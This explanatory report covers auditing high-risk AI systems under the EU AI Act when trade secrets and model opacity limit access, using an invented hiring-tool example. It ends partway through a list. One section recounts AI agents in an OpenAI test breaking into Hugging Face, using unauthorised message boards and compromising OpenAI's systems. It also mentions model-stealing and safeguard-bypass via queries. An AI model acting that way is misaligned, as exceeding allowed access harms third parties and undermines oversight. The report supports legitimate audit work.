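# Auditing high-risk AI systems when confidentiality and technical opacity limit access

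## What an auditor must establish and what stands in the way

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated requirements, ending in a reported conclusion. In the European Union, many of those requirements come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that places strict duties on high-risk systems. These are systems used in areas such as recruitment, biometrics and medical devices, where a bad output can lose someone a job or harm their health. Auditors of these systems often have to work without seeing the model itself, because the firm that built it may keep it secret. Even a fully disclosed model can be very hard to understand.

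In an invented example, a logistics company receives a thousand job applications a year, 600 from men and 400 from women, and buys a system to screen them. The system reads a CV and a short questionnaire and returns a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters mostly invite people from the top of the ranking. The supplier promises in its brochure that the system wrongly screens out no more than 5 per cent of suitable applicants. After a complaint, the company hires an auditor, who asks how the system decides. The supplier refuses to hand over the model's parameters or its training data, citing the confidentiality agreement in the purchase contract. The company can offer the auditor the instructions for use, a year of its own records, and its account on the system, which accepts applications and returns scores.

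This system would count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives tools that rank candidates or score their answers as examples of high-risk systems, even where recruiters can override the ranking. A tool that only sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database is not high-risk. The duties do not yet apply to anyone in recruitment. An amending regulation of 2026, published on EUR-Lex, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

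### Confidentiality and technical opacity

Confidentiality and technical opacity are separate obstacles for an auditor. Confidentiality is a legal or contractual refusal of access, which the supplier could lift by signing a waiver. Technical opacity is the difficulty of explaining what a model does, which remains even when the auditor has full access. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, refer to both when they describe the internals of AI systems as "not well understood (or even shared)".

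Confidentiality and technical opacity can each occur without the other. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight language model, but its behaviour is still hard to explain. A lender may keep a ten-rule scorecard secret even though a clerk could easily follow it.

To see why disclosure does not settle the matter, it helps to know what parameters are. They are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine its outputs. During training a computer adjusts them, over and over, until the model's outputs come close to the examples it was given, which in this case might be old applications and the recruiters' verdicts on them. Suppose the screening model were tiny and had learned only this:

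score = 50 + 4 × (years of experience) − 6 × (years out of work)

An auditor can read that formula at a glance and see that it does not include sex. But suppose the women and men who apply have the same experience on average, while the women have spent an average of 1.5 years out of work and the men 0.5. The women will then score 6 points lower on average (6 × 1.0). The auditor cannot calculate that gap from the formula alone, because it depends on who applies. Whether the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination also depends on whether it can be justified, which cannot be determined from the formula's parameters.

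A real screening model may have millions of parameters, and they do not correspond to named features of a CV. The program turns the CV into a long list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using a first batch of parameters, puts the results through a simple fixed function, and passes them to the next batch, until it produces a score. How any one parameter affects the score depends on the CV and on the other parameters. If the model has learned to penalise career breaks, the penalty is probably spread across thousands of unlabelled parameters.

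An auditor who obtains a model's parameters computes with them instead of reading them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what this makes possible: searching efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, studying the internal mechanisms behind an unwanted behaviour, and retraining the model slightly to bring out dormant abilities. Refusing access to the parameters therefore hinders an audit, though these methods still do not give a plain account of how the model decides.

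The supplier in the example has refused to hand over the training data and the parameters. The parameters are both secret and technically opaque. The training data is secret but not especially opaque. If it consists of old applications, an auditor could start sampling it the day it arrived.

### The parties and the auditors

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider is legally responsible for the system's conformity. A deployer uses the system in its own work, as the logistics company does. The Act does not define "supplier", but the word is useful for any firm that delivers the system, or a model or component inside it, and holds information the auditor wants. In the example, one firm is both provider and supplier. If the firm had built its product on a language model rented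 from a larger developer, that developer would probably hold the parameters, and the provider could not disclose them even if it wanted to.

What an auditor can demand depends largely on who appointed them. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation under audit and sees what it holds, which includes the parameters at the supplier but not at the logistics company. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, note that external auditors bring independence but lack access to internal processes, while internal auditors have that access but run a greater risk of collusion.

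A hired external auditor, like the one in the example, relies on two contracts, one with the client and one between the client and the supplier. The client cannot pass on information that it never received or that it has promised to keep confidential.

The law gives some auditors more access. A notified body is an independent organisation that a state designates to carry out conformity assessments, the checks that certain systems must pass before release. The European Commission's *Annex VII* text allows it to examine data sets, run its own tests and, as a last resort, access the trained model and its parameters. A market surveillance authority supervises systems already on the market, and *Article 74* entitles it to documentation and data sets, and to source code under stricter conditions. Under *Article 77*, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, get documents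 through that authority and can ask it to organise technical testing if the documents are not enough.

The hired auditor has none of these powers. In the example, the supplier will assess its own product, without a notified body. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act, and according to the amending regulation, only biometric systems on that list currently involve notified bodies.

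Outside researchers and journalists have no statutory or contractual right of access. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) observe in *Access Denied* that these auditors mostly get data on terms set by the organisation they are auditing. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to some data, but its audit provisions cover online platforms, not hiring tools.

A law may require an audit without specifying how the auditor will get access to the system. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Cen and Alur (2024) found in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules don't specify how the auditor is to access the algorithm.

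### Kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the parameters and internal computations. Documentary access covers records about the system, including design documents, descriptions of the data, test results and logs. Casper and colleagues use a broader term, "outside-the-box" access, which also includes source code and the training data itself.

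White-box access includes black-box access, since anyone who holds the model can run it. Documentary access is separate from both, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies it that way. An auditor might have every parameter without knowing where the training data came from, or have extensive documentation without ever having run the system.

The literature also uses the term "grey-box", which has no settled meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities a model computes before it gives its answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the typical position of a business that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and settings but not the parameters or training data. The logistics company is in that position, with black-box access and part of the documentary evidence.

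Researchers disagree about how much access a serious audit needs. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because outputs come from the system in use. Evidence from training data or a model's architecture is less conclusive, since the same data or architecture could have led to many different models. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to crash-testing it and inspecting every component as well. Casper and colleagues think black-box access alone is too weak for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur partly agree, accepting that black-box audits have blind spots and cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

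### Functionality, code and impact

Audits differ in what they examine as well as in how much access the auditor has. Mökander and colleagues apply a distinction from the audit literature to the AI Act. A functionality audit looks at the rationale for using a system, a code audit reviews its source code, and an impact audit investigates what effects its outputs have, how severe they are and how common. On their reading, conformity assessment contains elements of functionality and code auditing. Post-market monitoring, the provider's planned collection and analysis of evidence on how a released system performs, adds the impact audit. They were writing about the 2021 draft, whose article numbers have since changed, but the final Act includes both conformity assessment and post-market monitoring.

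In a functionality audit of the screening system, the auditor would ask what the score is meant to predict and why the supplier thought recruiters' past decisions were worth imitating for warehouse jobs. Most of the answers should be in the design documents.

Refusing an auditor access mainly obstructs the code audit. The term "code audit" suits older software better than learned models, because the same program can run a fair model and an unfair one. Cen and Alur note that two models with the same architecture can behave very differently if their parameters differ. A code audit must therefore also cover the parameters, which are hard to interpret as well as confidential.

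For impact, by contrast, the logistics company has the information. It knows whom it invited and whom it hired. The supplier may not, yet as the provider it has the duty to monitor. Mökander and colleagues note that, depending on the contract, the provider, the user or a third party may control the system's logs. A supplier that keeps its parameters confidential may find its customers just as reluctant to share information about their applicants.

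### Which questions need the parameters

"How does the system decide?" is a poor audit question because it combines several questions that require different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | If the parameters are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the error rate as claimed? | Scores for applicants whose suitability someone has judged independently | Answerable |
| Does the system treat groups alike? | Individual scores or outcomes, with each person's sex, age or ethnicity | Answerable as to results, much less so as to causes |
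| Was the training data suitable? | The data, or a detailed record of it | No difference; the refusal of the data is the block |
| Has the system changed? | Version records, or the same test applications run twice | Partly answerable |
| Why did this applicant score low? | The computations inside the model | Largely blocked |

Although the error rate looks the easiest to establish, it would be hard to check even without secrecy, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done in the job. "Suitable" therefore needs a definition before anyone can count mistakes. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, say that a testable claim must specify what is being assessed, the behaviour expected of it, the threshold for acceptance and the conditions. They are discussing claims that a system keeps working when circumstances change,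 but the supplier's 5 per cent figure needs the same details. If it means 5 per cent of those whom experienced recruiters would have invited, the auditor can have recruiters mark several hundred applications without seeing the scores, and then compare the results. A figure that the supplier measured on office jobs would be weak evidence about warehouse jobs.

On the treatment of groups, suppose the company's records show that it invited 120 of the 600 men and 60 of the 400 women. The selection rates are 20 and 15 per cent, and the ratio between them is 0.75. New York's bias audits rely on figures like these, which can be calculated without access to the model's parameters. The auditor does need demographic data such as each applicant's sex, and many employers never record ethnicity. The New York rules forbid inferring the missing data. When Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of this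 simple kind, common ways of trimming and anonymising the records strongly increased the auditor's errors.

The ratio of 0.75 also combines the effects of the system's scores and the recruiters' choices. An auditor can separate the two by comparing the scores of men and women. To find out what in the CVs produced the gap, the auditor would need more than this comparison, and the system's parameters would start to help.

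According to Casper and colleagues' comparison of audit techniques, evaluating the training data requires outside-the-box access, and even full white-box access to the model's parameters is no substitute. The auditor in the example should therefore probably press harder for the data, or at least a proper description of it, than for the parameters. The data can only suggest problems, however. It might show that very few women were among the past hires, but the same data can yield models that behave quite differently, so the auditor would have to look for the effect in the scores.

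To detect changes in the system over time, the auditor can keep 500 test applications and submit them again in six months. If the system gives the same application the same score on any one day, a different score six months later means that something in the system has changed. Identical scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the supplier may have altered how the model treats applications unlike those 500. Version records would reveal some of these changes and help to show whether there has been a "substantial modification", which *Article 3* defines as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The system may also perform worse without changing, if different people start to apply.

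The reason for an individual score is the hardest of the five to establish from outside. The auditor can delete a career break from a CV, resubmit it and see whether the score changes, which is good evidence of how the break affected that CV's score. Inferring how the model reasons in general from many such trials is much riskier. Casper and colleagues regard explanations based only on inputs and outputs as often unreliable, and warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still contain an undesirable bias. With access to the parameters, the auditor could look for that bias directly, though in a model of this size the search might well be inconclusive.

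## Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and audit rights

The supplier of the screening system refused the auditor's request, citing the confidentiality agreement in its contract with the logistics company. How far the supplier can legally refuse depends partly on trade secret law and partly on the wording of the agreement. It may also have good reasons to refuse.

### What a supplier is protecting

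The most obvious worry is that an audit could reveal trade secrets to a competitor. A firm may have spent years finding out which data and training settings produce a useful ranking, and a rival who learned them could skip that work. The people best qualified to audit the system may later work for a rival. According to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI, two developers of large AI models, fear that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to other companies.

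If the training data consists of old job applications, it contains the careers and contact details of people who never expected an auditor to read them, and data protection law limits what the supplier may pass on. This doesn't justify withholding all the data, since the supplier can offer a sample without names. There is also a security concern, because an applicant who knew exactly how the model weighs a CV could write one to suit it.

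Someone can also copy a supplier's model without access to its files. The tiny model from earlier assigns a fixed number of points to each year of experience and each year out of work. Someone who knows that form but not the numbers needs three test applications to copy it. An applicant with neither experience nor a career break scores 50, one with a year of experience scores 54, and one with a year out of work scores 44. To copy a real model, someone submits thousands of CVs, records the scores and trains a new model to reproduce them. The copy is approximate, but it may be good enough to sell.

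Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used queries to recover one complete layer from each of two OpenAI models for under 20 dollars in fees. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that people can also use query access to extract training data or bypass a model's safeguards.

Auditing a model may take far fewer queries than copying it. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and simulated auditors who estimated how differently each one treated two groups, using between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the models' internals did. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the numbers do not carry over to systems that assess CVs, but the result suggests that a supplier unwilling to open its model could allow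 more tests instead. That would not suit every audit, because access to the internals was decisive in a second experiment, on detecting developers who reported false outputs.

### When information is a trade secret

Under Article 2 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943), information is a trade secret only if it meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

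The screening model's parameters probably meet all three conditions. The 5 per cent error rate does not, because the supplier printed it in a brochure. An internal test report showing that the model scores women lower is a harder case. Keeping the report secret helps sales, but lawyers could dispute whether the directive protects that kind of value.

A confidentiality agreement can cover information that the directive does not protect. Two firms can agree to keep almost anything secret, and a firm that then discloses it is in breach of contract even if the information was never a trade secret. So the auditor has to check the contract as well as the law.

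The contract can also restrict testing. Article 3 of the directive allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty restricts them. A software licence that forbids benchmarking or reverse engineering may create such a duty. The logistics company has only an account on the supplier's servers, and it is debatable whether that counts as possession.

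Article 5 lists the exceptions. A trade secret claim fails against someone who disclosed the information:

- in exercising freedom of expression and information, including freedom of the press;
- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they acted to protect the general public interest;
- as a worker telling workers' representatives what they needed for their role;
- to protect another legitimate interest that the law recognises.

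The directive also leaves in force any law that requires a firm to give information to public authorities. But the Article 5 exceptions are only defences. They may protect an auditor who reveals evidence of discrimination, but they do not entitle the auditor to obtain that evidence.

### Where secrecy stops being an answer

A customer must still meet its own legal duties when a supplier keeps information secret. The leading case is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the police's use of live facial recognition software to scan crowds. The equality duty requires British public authorities to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes.

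An expert witness for Bridges said that such software can be biased, but he could not assess this product because the manufacturer would not release the details, citing commercial confidentiality. The court thought the manufacturer's refusal might be understandable, but it did not enable the police to meet their own duty, which they could not delegate. The police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. An officer had analysed the false alerts by sex and race, but he could not calculate error rates because the system almost immediately deleted the faces it did not match, so nobody knew how many men and women, or people of each race, had walked past the cameras.

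The court did not find that the software was biased or order the manufacturer to disclose anything. Its reasoning also rests on a duty that binds public bodies, and the logistics company is not one. Private employers in the EU must still obey discrimination law. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the employer's file on the appointment, but that an employer's complete refusal to provide information could help establish a presumption of discrimination. An employer that cannot explain its own ranking would struggle to rebut that presumption.

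In February 2025, the same court dealt with trade secrets directly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, argued that a trade secret prevented it from giving more detail.

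The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy case by case. National law therefore cannot exclude all trade secrets from the right of access.

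The ruling therefore lets an authority or a judge, rather than the company, decide what stays secret, and the claimant may never see the protected material. It also gives rights to the person scored, not to an auditor. If the logistics company's recruiters draw heavily on the score, a rejected applicant may well be able to rely on the ruling.

Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also entitles people significantly affected by decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The logistics company would owe that explanation without having the model, so it has its own reason to demand information from the supplier, preferably before it signs the contract.

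### Secrecy as a condition of official access

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. This duty expressly covers trade secrets and source code, subject to the exceptions in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers. They must secure that data and delete it once they no longer need it.

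Notified bodies, some of which may see a model's parameters, must also follow Article 31. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, it requires documented confidentiality procedures that cover subcontractors, and it binds staff to professional secrecy. It also requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider's competitors, which addresses the fear of leaks to a rival.

These rules make it hard for a supplier to refuse an authority on grounds of secrecy alone, though it can still dispute whether a particular request is strictly necessary. They help hired auditors much less. A private auditor working for a customer is probably not "involved in the application" of the Act, so the supplier cannot rely on Article 78 to protect its secrets and needs a contract that does.

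### When the provider does not have the model

A provider that builds on a rented language model has no parameters to hand over. It sends each CV to the developer's servers and gets text or numbers back, and it may know little more about the model than the logistics company does.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks.

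The reservation for trade secrets is weaker here than it may look. Recital 88 of the Act says third parties should assist the provider "without compromising" their intellectual property or trade secrets, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding on their own. The binding reservation, in Article 25(5), refers to paragraphs 2 and 3, which concern firms that take over the provider's role from someone else. A component supplier could still cite the recital to argue that "necessary" should be read narrowly. The provider could reply that it must be able to comply fully, even if that requires information the supplier would rather keep confidential.

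Makers of general-purpose models also owe a minimum set of information to the firms that build on them. Annex XII lists it:

- the model's intended tasks, the systems it can go into and the acceptable uses;
- its release date, distribution methods and licence;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the software, hardware and technical means needed to integrate it;
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
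- information about the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, its origin and how the developer curated it.

The developer has to disclose the number of parameters but not their values. The list includes the release date but omits the results of bias tests, which matter far more for a hiring system. Most of the items help a programmer connect the model to a product, and only the last helps an auditor much. The developer's duty to disclose this information is also subject to trade secret protection.

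A downstream provider that gets too little information can complain under Article 89, but must give reasons. The article does not mention deployers or their auditors, so the logistics company would have to press its own supplier, which would then have to press the developer.

### A confidentiality agreement, clause by clause

The auditor depends on the agreement for whatever the law leaves open. Small differences in its wording can decide whether an audit is possible, as in these invented terms for the screening system.

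| Clause | Wording that blocks the audit | Wording that leaves it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All information about the product, including its scores | A list of protected items, which excludes the customer's records and the auditor's results |
| Persons | The customer's employees only | A named outside auditor who signs the same terms |
| Permitted tests | No testing, benchmarking or reverse engineering | Up to 5,000 test applications, with no use of the results to build a rival product |
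| Storage | Return or destroy everything on request | Supplier's files stay in a secure place; the auditor keeps working papers for six years |
| Publication | Only with the supplier's written approval | After 30 days in which the supplier may comment |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Listed secrets only; the auditor may disclose the effect on the conclusions |
| Danger | No exception | The auditor must promptly warn the customer and may warn the authorities |
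| Termination | At any time, without reasons | For serious breach only; the auditor may report on work already done |

Real agreements combine both kinds of wording. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt makes the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential. Another requires OpenAI's written approval before the tester publishes anything. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are fair concerns, but an approval power without stated limits would also let a company block a report for being unfavourable.

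A third excerpt is less restrictive for the tester. Its duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover results from publicly released models that appear in non-commercial research. If the screening system's supplier accepted a similar exemption for paid audits, the auditor could publish the results of tests run through a customer's ordinary account.

The clause on who may carry out the audit can protect a secret, but it can also let the supplier choose its own auditor. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work on its premises. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the company must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI's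 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists cool-off periods among its protocols. Such rules directly address the fear of leaks, and an auditor can accept them if the supplier has to give one of the agreed reasons each time it objects to someone.

If a confidentiality agreement bans reverse engineering, it needs an exception for the audit. Auditors commonly test for discrimination by removing a career break from a CV and submitting it again, and the ban could cover this because it also reveals how the model works. A cap on the number of queries would protect the supplier better than a blanket ban. The storage clause should let auditors keep some working papers, because they cannot defend the report later if they have destroyed them all. Technical arrangements can let auditors inspect files that never leave the supplier's control.

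Redaction causes the most trouble. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Similarly, a list of the CV features that most affect a hiring system's score would be useful to a competitor and would also be the best evidence of discrimination.

One solution is to let the company have confidential information redacted but let the auditor disclose that something is missing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo Research, another of the four organisations, agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI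 formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

Transluce has a similar right to explain restrictions that meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management, will receive the unredacted findings.

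The clause on danger should expressly permit the auditor to warn that a system is harming people. A general exception for disclosures "required by law" is not enough, because the auditor may discover harm that no law requires them to report. Article 87 of the AI Act gives some protection by applying the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements. That directive also protects contractors, and an agreement cannot waive its protections. But it covers breaches of the law, so it may not protect an auditor who warns about a system that causes harm lawfully.

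Even good terms may offer less access than the company promised. OpenAI's chief executive had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but safety researchers told NPR that the November programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

### Audit rights in the purchase contract

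A confidentiality agreement controls what an auditor may do with information. To get that information, the customer needs an audit right, and the best time to obtain one is before paying.

The EU's model contractual clauses for public purchases of AI, updated in 2025, offer ready-made wording in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. The full version requires the supplier to provide the information needed to show that it complies with the clauses, and to cooperate with audits by the buyer or someone acting for it. Its terms closely follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data, record-keeping and human oversight, so the auditor has definite standards to check against. The light version requires less of the supplier, so an auditor has less to check.

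The model clauses are voluntary, and they leave subjects such as intellectual property and liability to the main contract. A broad secrecy clause there could therefore override the audit right, unless the contract provides that the audit right prevails. A private firm like the logistics company can also use the wording, but a buyer with a thousand applicants a year may lack the bargaining power to make a supplier accept it.

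### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have their hiring tools audited but leaves access to negotiation, and the tool's vendor often holds much of the data. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime.

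Auditors described practical and cultural difficulties in getting data. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so vendors, employers and auditors had to negotiate the answers among themselves. The interviewees disagreed so widely about what a legitimate auditor does that the researchers identified four auditor roles. The study's sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is.

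The city's rules partly address the shortage of data. An employer may rely on an audit that pools records from several users of the same tool, provided the employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling makes the audit easier to arrange but may hide a problem at one employer. If the logistics company's applicants made up 2 per cent of the pool, its selection ratio of 0.75 would barely affect the published figure.

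Employers also decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, but could not determine from outside whether the others were breaking the law or had concluded that it did not apply to them.

### The investigation at OpenAI

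An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 left a much fuller record of negotiated access. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills that July, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

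The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, what their reasoning was, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the hacking test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix the problem.

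OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the first date because a model had gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and the last because the agents had made their final meaningful attack on Hugging Face then. The investigators' evidence supported the end date for the attacks on Hugging Face. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both fell outside the investigation.

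The investigators first had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because their draft reports noted the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

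The hired auditor could use the same method. If the supplier produced a log of every application it had scored, the auditor could pick 100 applicants at random from the logistics company's emails and check whether they all appeared in the log.

The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a reasonable safety measure, but it meant nobody could test how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances.

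OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. For intellectual property reasons, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although the private version contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the front of the report, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted.

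The result is good evidence of what the agents did over a few days in July, but it provides no evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which is probably the first thing a customer or regulator would want to know.

The investigators were also there by invitation. METR acknowledges that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with an enforceable right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

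## Conformity assessment: what can be checked before release

A notified body has legal rights of access when it carries out a conformity assessment. But providers of recruitment systems assess their own products, so no outsider gets a statutory right to inspect the model before release.

A conformity assessment checks a high-risk AI system against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. These cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Few of them include numerical thresholds. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider has to work out what that means for its product.

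### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, also rewrote the article's rules on products.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider, by internal control (Annex VI) | 2 December 2027 |
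| Biometric systems that follow harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body (Annex VII), as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body (Annex VII) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the law on that product requires, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider of a biometric system may do its own assessment only if it has applied such standards in full, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If the system needs an outside assessment and police, immigration or asylum authorities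 will use it, a market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a notified body.

For products, the assessment that product law already requires also covers the AI requirements. The notified body that examines a medical device also examines the AI in it, with most of the access that Annex VII provides. A manufacturer can avoid outside assessment only if the product's own law allows it and the manufacturer has applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. The 2026 amendment removed machinery from this group, and the Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

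Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital in the amending regulation, a system counts as sold once the provider has sold the first unit of that type and model, so the provider can go on selling identical copies to new customers after the start date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

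The logistics company has already bought its screening system. If the supplier doesn't change the design, it may never have to assess the system, and an auditor who asks for the conformity file may find that none exists. A supplier that keeps retraining its model has a weaker case for avoiding assessment, although the Act doesn't define how much retraining counts as a significant change in design. From here on, we assume that the supplier releases a redesigned version in 2028, so the duties apply.

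### Internal control

Annex VI has only four points. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which requires procedures for matters such as design, testing and data. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation.

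Annex VI does not require the person who carries out the assessment to be independent of the developers, and it does not require anyone to repeat a test. A careful supplier would give the job to an internal auditor who reports to the board, but the annex also allows the supplier to give it to the engineer who built the model.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which it issues under its "sole responsibility". Annex V requires the declaration to name the system, list any harmonised standards used, and give the name and function of the person who signed. The provider must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years, in case an authority asks for them.

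This procedure does give outsiders some information, because a provider of a recruitment system must register it in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. Under Annex VIII, the entry includes a copy of the declaration, the instructions for use, and a short description of the system's inputs and operating logic. From 2028 the hired auditor could therefore read the supplier's claims without asking permission, but the supplier would still hold the evidence for them.

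A provider's public claims can also be useful to an auditor, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its sales material, instructions and technical documentation. If a provider advertises a system for screening warehouse staff but its instructions give error rates only for office jobs, the auditor has found a gap without seeing any internal documents.

A provider that builds on someone else's model must still declare that the whole system conforms, relying on what it learns under the Article 25(4) agreement. Since the 2026 amendment, a breach of that article can lead to a fine, which gives the provider a better argument when a model developer is slow to answer.

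The Commission could extend outside assessment to recruitment without new legislation. Article 43(6) lets it move any of the uses in points 2 to 8 to the notified-body procedure, in whole or in part. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### How far a notified body can look

Annex VII gives a notified body more access as its questions become harder to answer:

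1. The body reads the technical documentation, and separately assesses the provider's quality management system.
2. Under point 4.3, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and limited to what its tasks require. The provider can arrange this remotely.
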